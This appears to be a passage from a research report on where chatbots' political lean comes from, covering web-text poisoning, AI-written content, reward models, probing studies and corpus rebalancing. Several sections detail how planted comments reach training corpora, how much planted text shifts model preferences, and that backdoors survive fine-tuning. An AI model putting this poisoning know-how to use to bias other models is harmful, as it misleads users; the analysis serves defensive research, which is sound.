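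Documents planted to change a model's opinion have to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject. If a corpus had 100,000 documents that take a side on rent control, 64,000 of them in favour, adding 250 documents against it would lower the share in favour from 64 to 63.8 per cent. But if 250 documents contain a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, those documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow the phrase.

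A false claim about an obscure subject is more like the trigger than like a claim about rent control, because few other pages mention the subject. If ten accurate pages mention a candidate for a county office, 250 false ones would make up 96 per cent of the pages about that person. This shortage of accurate text is the training equivalent of a data void, a search query that returns few reliable results.

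*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues replaced one in every 100,000 medical training tokens with misinformation. The resulting model gave harmful answers, but standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Kunst and colleagues infer that a sustained political campaign could also bias later models. That is plausible for narrow factual claims, but a campaign about abortion would have to compete with an enormous amount of existing text.

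The same paper cites an experiment by Bowen and colleagues in which 25 to 100 bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 introduced harmful behaviour into models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were more susceptible. However, developers choose their fine-tuning examples, so a web post is much less likely to end up in that data than in a web crawl.

NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found models may do much better on questions about false stories when their training data includes fact-checking articles. A model's answers may therefore depend as much on how many people corrected a falsehood as on how many repeated it.

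### From a comment section to a corpus

Most people who want to influence a corpus do not own a popular website, but many sites publish comments from strangers. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely such a comment is to end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies of those pages with short texts of their own. They then ran the copies through the extraction tool and filters that the Olmo team used for Dolma 3. The comment survived extraction 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the surviving pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent of all pages. The table applies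 their rates to a million pages.

| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages picked at random from the crawl | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 1,300 |

Most of the losses occur because a page has no comments. The filters then evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment's survival depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, not significantly different from pages with planted comments. The filters were not designed to detect manipulation and did not detect it. The estimate therefore also applies roughly to comments that bots have already posted. On a page that has comments, these have about a one in 20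 chance of reaching the corpus.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3. But the comparison assumes that someone has tried to comment on every page in the archive, so it shows how exposed the corpus is, not how much planted text it contains. At the same success rate, someone would have to try to comment on about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into a corpus.

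The true success rate may be lower, because the researchers cannot tell from a saved page whether the live site would have blocked an automated comment. The estimate also comes from a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones or drop comments altogether. The researchers tested advertisements too and found that they do not reach the corpus, because the pages that crawlers save usually lack the advertisement's text.

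### What planted text did to small models

Graf's team tested whether such text changes a model by pretraining models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with a trace of planted text. This is closer to real training than the experiments on partisan text, which added concentrated political material to finished models. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry, the researchers wrote 60 short exchanges giving reasons such as safety or comfort, then used 40 for training and held back 20 for the test.

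The test compared how likely a model was to give an answer favouring the promoted brand and how likely it was to give the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent, and the models trained without planted text scored between 51 and 57. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, before and after this post-training, for four of the five model sizes.

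| Model size (parameters) | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.001% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, one planted token in 100,000 moved the score by 11 points. A hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the effect. Post-training removed most of the shift, particularly in the larger models. With the most planted text, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest under 15 per cent. With only 20 test questions per rivalry, the one or two points that remain in the larger models could be due to chance.

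The base models' results also suggest that the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the corpus. Larger models were trained on more text, so the lowest dose was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At the middle dose of 0.01 per cent, or 260,000 planted tokens, the smallest model shifted by 9.5 points, not much less than the largest model did at its lowest dose.

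In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, about 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used might noticeably shift a base model's preference between two brands, if the effect depends on the total amount of such text. If it depends on the text's share of the corpus, the same shift would take more than a million comments. Their largest model is too small to show which is right.

Applying the findings about brands to politics is an inference. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, so the planted text made up much of what the model saw on the subject, whereas training data contains a great deal about abortion and immigration. Companies also train their chatbots to handle political questions, while the post-training in this experiment included nothing about cars, aircraft or vaccines. Both differences suggest that planted text would have a smaller effect on well-known political issues.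 The experiment may be a better guide to its effect on a little-known politician or a new policy that the rest of the corpus barely mentions.

Backdoors may be harder to remove. Graf and colleagues cite work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors planted during pretraining could survive fine-tuning and safety training. Ordinary chat examples rarely contain the trigger phrase, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

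### How much of the web do bots write?

Bot posts and AI-written posts overlap but are not the same, since bots can repost human writing and people can post text from a chatbot. Kunst and colleagues describe campaign apps that send thousands of real supporters a political message, reworded by AI to suit each person, to post under their own names. In a tally of documents for and against a policy, these posts would be counted as thousands of separate opinions, even though one organiser is behind them all.

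Counts show that the volume of AI-written text is growing. NewsGuard first reported 49 news sites written almost entirely by AI, and its list has since reached 3,749. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, 93,713 agents had written 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by 5 March 2026, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026). Neither count measures the share of the web that AI writes, because each covers only sites that someone has already identified.

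Estimating that share requires software that recognises AI-written text, which is difficult with short posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a demanding test from 73,521 real messages on Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two models used each user's earlier messages to imitate that user, writing a reply at the same point in the same conversation.

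The researchers scored detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI message a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also tested the detectors on a collection of Twitter posts that included some from accounts identified as AI-powered from their own messages.

| Detector | Imitated Reddit and Telegram users | Twitter accounts |
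|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (existing) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| FastDetectGPT (existing) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Best new detector on the imitated users | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Best new detector on Twitter | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The new detectors did very well on messages like those they had trained on, but much worse on real bots. On Twitter, the existing detectors were only slightly better than guessing. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts can reduce the errors, but a corpus does not usually identify the author of each comment.

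Such error rates make it very hard to estimate how much of a corpus is AI-written. If t is the true share of AI-written posts, s the share of them that a detector catches and f the share of human posts it wrongly flags, then the share it flags in total is

m = s × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (m − f)/(s − f)

A detector that caught 70 per cent of AI-written posts and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of human ones would flag 34 per cent of the posts on a forum where AI wrote 10 per cent. A researcher who knew both rates could calculate the true share, but one who put the false-alarm rate at 33 per cent instead of 30 would get a figure under 3 per cent. Such an error is easy to make because people's writing differs between forums and languages.

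It is more certain that AI-generated text on social media has increased than how much of it there is. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a substantial increase since 2022. A detector that makes the same mistakes every year can still show a rise, though it would overstate the rise if people picked up phrases from chatbots.

### Does model-written text amplify a lean?

Once AI-written text is on the web, later models can train on it. Whether this strengthens a political lean depends on how closely a model reproduces the mix of views in its training data and on how much of that data is still human writing.

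If a model trained on the 64 per cent rent-control corpus wrote supporting and opposing texts in exactly that proportion, adding its texts to the corpus would change nothing. But at a temperature of 0.5, about 76 per cent of its texts would support rent control. If models write a fraction a of each new corpus and people write the rest, still with 64 per cent in favour, then the new share p′ follows from the old share p:

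p′ = (1 − a) × 0.64 + a × p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]

If models write a tenth of the corpus, support rises from 64 per cent to 65.2 in the first round and settles at about 65.4. If they write half of it, support reaches 70 per cent in the first round and eventually about 78.5. If they wrote everything, it would rise to 76, 91 and then 99 per cent over successive rounds. Human writing therefore limits the amplification, and a modest amount of model-written text adds little.

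Not all experiments show this amplification. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found in fine-tuned models would strengthen a feedback loop, but repeated training that began with senators' tweets tended to produce more neutral text. Both experiments used concentrated political text, not a web corpus.

Some developers use one model to rephrase web pages before another trains on them, and claims can also survive this step. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing removed the signal from planted text that consisted of unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model write nonsense. But about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Rephrasing may therefore protect better against hidden triggers than against propaganda written in ordinary sentences.

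Most AI-written text on the web probably comes from chatbots, not base models, so it carries whatever political lean the chatbots acquired in post-training. The way one company trains its chatbot to discuss taxes or immigration could therefore affect the web text that another company uses for pretraining. Researchers might be able to tell whether this has begun by comparing the political stances of pages crawled before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They would have to use the same sites in both periods, because many news outlets have since blocked crawlers.

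## Does the lean come from web text or from later training?

Web text and post-training both shape a chatbot's politics, but researchers can separate their effects only in a few open models. In Olmo 3, the best documented of these, the base model already took mostly left-leaning positions, and post-training made them firmer. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers keep the base models private.

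### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model picks up the lean in pretraining and post-training only makes it easier to see. Ceron and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 at each stage of training fit this view. The base model's stances on eight policies pointed the same way as the finished chatbot's, although two were too weak to be statistically significant. The correlation between the model's stances and those in its training data was 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, a rise too small to mean much with only eight policies.

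The other explanation is that developers and the people who rate answers create the lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in which base models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after post-training.

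These findings conflict partly because base models are hard to question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* reports that the base version of OLMo used in the 2025 study answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, so its answers cannot be used to infer its politics. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so it was close to undecided on most questions. After post-training, the average was 50 per cent and the standard deviation 41 points, so the model strongly favoured one answer on most questions. Post-training could have amplified faint preferences from the web text or introduced new ones, and the answers alone do not show which.

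### How example answers and preference pairs carry politics

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's stances even when nobody chose the examples for their politics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (instructions and answers written by a language model). They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

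On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The stances in the examples explain the difference, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, so some of the increase in support may come from a habit of agreeing rather than a political position.

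The result may also explain why left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more in Olmo 3's post-training data than in its web text. Developers often train new models on answers from earlier chatbots, and the new models can pick up those chatbots' lean. Ceron and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The next step usually uses preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. If raters tend to choose the answer that favours rent control, the model will learn that preference. But the two answers in a standard pair often take the same side and differ mainly in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two standard collections of pairs and reported minimal changes in stance, although one of their three training methods raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is too large to call minimal.

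The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation now changed the models' stances considerably, and more so when the pairs favoured a stance the models already held. An older method called PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier version, changed almost nothing. The political effect of preference data therefore depends on how much the paired answers differ politically and on the training method.

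### How a reward model adds to an existing lean

PPO and similar methods use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, so that its scores r predict which answer raters will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters prefer "support" for rent control to "oppose" 64 times in 100. The reward model matches them when its scores differ by log(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result as the old probability of each answer multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the weight of the reward against the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. For two answers, this means

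log(new odds of A) = log(old odds of A) + β(r_A − r_B)

The earlier model's odds come from pretraining and the example answers, and the reward model then shifts them. If the earlier model chose "support" 64 per cent of the time, the new model will choose it 76 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 91 per cent at β = 3. If the raters had instead preferred "oppose" by the same margin, the new model would choose "support" exactly 50 per cent of the time at β = 1.

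Two modest leans in the same direction can therefore produce a strong one. But an evenly divided model would also reach 76 per cent if β were 2, so someone who sees only the finished chatbot cannot tell how much each stage contributed.

### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay's team at MIT tested whether reward models lean politically. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

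Raters' opinions could explain that result, so the researchers also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They trained three sizes of the base model Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered science questions, Wikipedia facts, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

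Political content left in the data is unlikely to have caused the lean. The researchers found it in about 2 per cent of the misconceptions dataset and under 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked for differences in style, such as more frequent use of "not" in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that counted short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets.

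A second possibility is that the facts favour the left on some topics. The results by topic give this limited support. The table, calculated from the researchers' regression, shows how much higher right-leaning statements scored than left-leaning ones, so a negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on facts |
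|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The reward models trained on facts favoured the left most on labour unions, although a science quiz provides little evidence about the merits of unions. If a link between facts and left-wing positions caused the lean, the models should favour the left most on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strongest.

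Another remaining possibility is that the reward models inherited the lean from their base model. All the reward models trained on facts started from Pythia, which was pretrained on The Pile, whose political text leans left. In *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Fulay's team suggests that models may already associate truth with one side of politics and that training on facts may strengthen the association. However, Pythia's own answers showed no statistically significant stance on four of Ceron's eight policies, so any such association is hard to see before this training. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right, despite its instructions. Repeating the experiment with statements by human partisans, and with base models pretrained on different mixes of political text, would help to separate these explanations.

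Christian and colleagues show that reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built on, but they did not measure left-right lean. They compared how reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. In the team's own training runs with identical data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 preference pairs, which still did not close the gap between either model and Qwen.

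### Do newer reward models lean left?

No direct answer exists for the newest reward models. The broadest recent test, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), covered 27 models but measured stereotypes, safety and moral judgement, not political lean. The five models it examined most closely tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour stereotypes about gender and occupation, so a reward model can look progressive on one subject and traditional on another.

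Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) seems to contradict the MIT study. Elle converted seven reward models' scores for the options in 493 American survey questions into probabilities, then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The best match was with Southerners with less formal education, who are not typically liberal.

Two of the seven reward models, from OpenAssistant and UltraRM, were also in the MIT study, so the methods must account for at least some of the difference. The MIT test records which of two opposing statements scores higher. Elle's measure compares the whole spread of answers, so a model that scores every option similarly could resemble a divided group while slightly favouring the left.

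*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that the aims of post-training themselves produce the lean. Developers want chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the paper holds that these aims overlap with left-leaning principles. Bhatia's results count against a strong version of this claim. One of the two standard collections of pairs was written to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, and training on it hardly changed the model's stances on abortion.

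### Balanced text with partisan structure underneath

Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B looked inside the model instead of relying on its answers. For the first, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the chatbot version's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At each of the model's 32 layers, a simple classifier called a probe learned to predict the author's party from that activity. The probe defines a direction, ŵ, and the partisan score of any text is

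s = h · ŵ

where h is the list of 4,096 numbers that describes the model's activity at that layer. At layer 18, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. Yet when Tam simply asked the chatbot to name the author's party, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. Many tweets contain no political clue, which lowers the second figure more than the first.

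Tam then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it wrote. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model described fairer and more effective health care when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also invented quotations from real politicians. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, at least when someone manipulates it. Removing the direction did not make every answer neutral, so the model must also store partisan information elsewhere.

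The second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), gave 84 sentence openings to this chatbot and to its base model. The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chatbot called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on both sides. The range of partisan scores was less than a quarter as wide after post-training.

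Tam also broke the activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and found five with clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some were active in the base model, but none were active in the chatbot on any prompt. When Tam artificially activated a feature for progressive advocacy, the base model wrote progressive arguments, while the chatbot's text stayed balanced.

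Tam concludes that post-training cuts the connection between the model's partisan structure and its output, but "weakens" would be more accurate, because in the first study a push along the full direction reversed the same chatbot's stances. A user's politics might have a similar effect if the model infers them from the conversation, but neither study tested this.

Partisan structure also does not imply a political lean. To summarise a speech or identify a slogan, a model needs some representation of how Democrats and Republicans write. The chatbot's average partisan score was slightly on the Republican side even though its text was balanced, and about two thirds of that average was a constant that came from the collection of tweets. Tam trained the probe only on the chatbot, which further weakens the comparison with the base model. The base model's scores show how widely its activity varied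 along the probe's direction, but they do not reliably place it on the left or right.

Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced choices between "agree" and "disagree", which don't allow a balanced answer. That could explain Llama 3.1's lean, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 gave mostly one-sided left-leaning answers to the Washington Post's open-ended questions.

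### Training a lean away

Developers can also use post-training to make a model more even-handed. Phan and colleagues did this with consistency training, which rewards a model for treating opposing political subjects alike. They trained Qwen3-14B this way with about 1,000 prompts and two kinds of reward.

The first reward was for balanced language. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer and placed it on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers in the middle earned the most. The researchers multiplied this reward by another for helpfulness, so the model could not score well by avoiding the question. The second reward, used on separate prompts, was for helpfulness alone. Both were needed because training only for balance would encourage vague answers, and training only for helpfulness would encourage the model to argue whatever the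 user asked for.

The model's score for using similar rhetoric on both sides rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading commercial model tested. On a separate set of paired requests that Anthropic published, even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

These scores measure consistency, and a model can treat both sides alike while still preferring one. The researchers report that the trained model became more centrist on a test of policy preferences, but they also say it stayed within the same range as before. The sample answers define what counts as balanced, so any slant in them would pass to the model. The topics are mostly American, and the test did not include long conversations.

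Post-training can also give a model a political identity. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to speak for political parties. Example answers taught it to say "we will" instead of "the party proposes", but under hostile questioning it fell back on neutral, encyclopedic prose. A second round of training, with preference pairs that marked neutral answers as worse, was meant to correct this. In the experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned partisan models on roughly balanced answers, which brought the models back to equal agreement with both American parties.

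Companies have also made adjustments, though outsiders can rarely isolate the effect. In a statement about its Llama 4 models, quoted in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Meta said that leading models "historically have leaned left". When Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the Political Compass Test, Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), while the other five scored between −1.10 and −1.23. Meta's efforts may have reduced the lean, but changes in the pretraining data could also have reduced it.

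Grok differs more clearly from its competitors. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal) in role-played scenarios. Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8, not significantly different from zero. Moving a model to the right does not necessarily make it even-handed. On Anthropic's paired requests, Grok 4.3 scored 53 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent.

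Anthropic also gives Claude written instructions on even-handedness, which the software adds to each conversation without changing the model itself. When Phan and colleagues tested these instructions, Claude's rhetoric became more consistent but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount.

### How much each stage accounts for

No study has measured what share of a chatbot's lean comes from pretraining and what share from post-training. Olmo 3 provides the best evidence that the direction of a lean can be present before post-training. The experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 show that the choice of example answers in post-training can then change how often a model takes a side. On one topic, this changed more than a third of a model's answers. These are all small open models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

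Commercial chatbots differ in how much they lean, even though their developers probably use overlapping web crawls. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. Shared web text cannot easily explain so large a gap, so post-training is the more likely cause. Shared web text more easily explains why most chatbots lean in the same direction, but similar raters or training on one another's answers could also be the reason.

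Researchers could measure both effects by extending the pretraining experiment outlined earlier, giving each base model two kinds of post-training instead of one. If the effects added up, as in the equation for log odds, the same post-training would shift every base model by the same amount. Bhatia's results suggest that it might not, since direct preference optimisation moved models further in the direction they already leaned.

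## What can developers do about the data?

Developers can document their training data, audit its political and demographic content, change which pages they keep and how often they repeat them, and screen out planted text. They can also leave the corpus unchanged and correct a political lean in post-training, as Phan and colleagues did. No one has yet measured how much any change to pretraining data would alter a large model's political lean, so the evidence for each option is indirect. Most of the options also have side effects.

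### Documentation and audits

Dataset documentation records where a corpus came from, how its makers filtered it and what it contains. Researchers have designed standard templates for it, such as datasheets, which list questions for a dataset's makers to answer. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that recent ones still follow these templates but describe data filters only in general terms. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text but does not identify them.

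Documenting a corpus lets outsiders find problems in it, though it doesn't change the corpus itself. OpenAI described its GPT-3 filter in enough detail for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it and find out which school newspapers it favoured. But Graf and colleagues warn that people who want to plant text in an open corpus can use its published filters to work out what will get through.

To audit a corpus for political balance, a developer would classify a random sample of it before training, which takes less computation than classifying every document. From 473,837 documents in Dolma 3, Ceron and colleagues estimated 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.73 to 1.82). The developer could repeat the count after filtering, deduplication and mixing to see which step changed the balance. People would also need to label a random sample of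 ordinary pages to measure the classifier's false-alarm rate.

General quality scores cannot replace a political audit, because they can improve even as less of the data comes from highly factual news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text with a high score for educational value rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. But the share from highly factual news outlets fell by about 40 per cent between 2020 and 2025.

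Post-training data is small enough to check more thoroughly than pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues classified Olmo 3's whole preference dataset and found that 5,146 of its 223,736 English documents took a political side, few enough for a small team to read in full.

### Testing filters on dialects and groups

Before using a filter, developers can run it on text by and about different groups and compare how much it removes. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier this way on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception.

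Filters differ widely in what they remove. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two toxicity classifiers on the same web text, the one used for The Pile flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. A quality filter that used Wikipedia as its example of good writing removed 15 per cent of all the sentences tested but kept about 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Developers therefore have to test each filter separately.

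These tests depend on knowing which text belongs to which group. The classifier that Deas and colleagues used to find African American Language was often wrong. Equal removal rates are also not always the right target, since a filter against pornography will remove more mentions of women than of men. Asking members of a group to read a sample of the removed text would help show whether the filter made mistakes.

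A filter test also cannot detect writing that never entered the crawl. To address this, the developers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, held events where language researchers helped choose which websites to collect. This takes far more work than downloading Common Crawl, and the choice of participants affects which sites are chosen.

### Recovering reliable news

More than half of the news outlets rated high for factual reporting block OpenAI's training crawler, and many restrictions don't appear in robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which robots.txt rules restricted 5 per cent of C4, while websites' terms of service restricted 45 per cent.

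Companies can pay for access to news, but a licence does not necessarily put that news into the training data. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its partnerships may cover the right to display a publisher's content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI lawyer cited the company's contract with the Associated Press as an example of working with copyright holders. Outsiders cannot tell how much licensed news OpenAI uses for training and how much it only shows in search results.

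Developers may need licences even for newspaper articles that are already in Common Crawl's archive. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply websites' opt-outs to public datasets. If it applies today's opt-outs to old pages, it loses articles that Common Crawl collected before the newspapers blocked crawlers. But licensing is expensive, which favours large AI companies, and they have little reason to negotiate with every small local paper.

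A cheaper option is to give more weight to the outlets that still allow crawling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling to keep datasets representative, without specifying a method. Pollsters have a similar problem when some groups answer surveys less often, and they correct for it with weights. If a fraction b of a group of outlets blocks the crawler, the weight for the rest is

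weight = 1/(1 − b)

With the blocking rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured, each remaining neutral outlet would get a weight of 1/(1 − 0.58), or 2.4. Left-leaning outlets would get 1.2 and right-leaning ones 1.04. This weighting assumes that the remaining outlets resemble those that blocked the crawler. If the large newspapers with foreign correspondents have blocked it, repeating articles from smaller ones will not replace their reporting.

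### A worked example of rebalancing

Developers could also try to equalise the amount of left-leaning and right-leaning text. In the framework of Albalak and colleagues, data selection assigns each document a whole number, where 0 removes the document, 1 keeps it, and a higher number repeats it. To rebalance the data, developers would choose these numbers according to each document's political lean.

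In the sample from Dolma 3, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. At those rates, a corpus of 10,000 documents would have 384 that lean left and 217 that lean right. A developer could reach parity by randomly dropping 167 left-leaning documents, about 43 per cent of them. Alternatively, the developer could include 167 of the right-leaning documents twice, so that each right-leaning document appears 1.77 times on average.

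| Version of the corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Neutral | Share taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 384 | 217 | 9,399 | 6.0% |
| After dropping left-leaning documents | 217 | 217 | 9,399 | 4.4% |
| After repeating right-leaning documents | 384 | 384 (217 different ones) | 9,399 | 7.6% |

Dropping documents removes information unrelated to their politics. A left-leaning article about a strike may be the only account of what the company offered its workers. Repeating documents avoids this loss, and a factor of 1.77 is modest compared with the seven repeats that the Olmo team allowed for its best pages. But repetition adds no new arguments or facts, and a model is more likely to memorise text it sees several times. In OLMo 2's data, much of the right-leaning text came from blogs and forums, so repeating it would show a model the same posts more often without adding a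 wider range of conservative writing.

Either method could leave the data unbalanced, because both depend on the classifier. Ceron and colleagues combined two models, which together found 75 per cent of right-leaning news articles but only 59 per cent of left-leaning ones. If the same rates applied to Dolma 3 and there were no false alarms, the true numbers would be about 651 left-leaning and 289 right-leaning documents. Dropping 167 of the left-leaning documents would make the audit's two counts equal, but 484 would remain, or 1.7 for every right-leaning document.

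### When balance reduces representation

Balancing the data politically can conflict with representing groups fairly, because some subjects appear mainly in documents from one side. Ceron and colleagues found that minority rights and gender equality were among the main topics of left-leaning documents but not of right-leaning ones.

As an invented example, suppose that 40 of the 384 left-leaning documents and 4 of the 217 right-leaning ones are about minority rights. Dropping 43 per cent of the left-leaning documents at random would leave about 23 of the 40. The number of left- and right-leaning documents on minority rights would then fall from 44 to 27, or by almost 40 per cent, while the whole corpus would shrink by less than 2 per cent. Neutral documents on the subject would remain, but the corpus would lose much of the writing that argues for these groups.

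Repeating right-leaning documents would keep all 44 documents on minority rights and raise the right-leaning share of the text on that topic from 9 to 15 per cent. Balancing each topic separately would have a much larger effect, because the developer would have to drop 36 of the 40 left-leaning documents on minority rights or count each of the four right-leaning ones ten times.

The developer could instead exempt documents on minority rights, but reaching parity would then require removing 49 per cent of the other left-leaning documents, including those on housing and energy. This would protect the representation of minority rights in the data, but it requires a political decision about which subjects deserve protection.

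It is not known how such losses would affect a model. But training on partisan text slightly changed how accurately Feng and colleagues' models judged posts about different groups, so developers have a reason to repeat their tests on identity groups after any rebalancing.

### Keeping out planted text

Graf and colleagues suggest three defences for training data but have not tested them. The first is to handle user comments separately, instead of judging each page as a whole. A program that recognises comment sections could discard them or apply stricter rules to them.

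Discarding comments would also remove the opinions of people who comment on articles but never write a web page. Stricter rules would keep some of those comments but could not rely on obvious signs of manipulation. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, planted text that looked like a chatbot conversation moved the largest base model's brand preference by 19.0 percentage points, and plain sentences without labels moved it almost as much, by 18.2 points.

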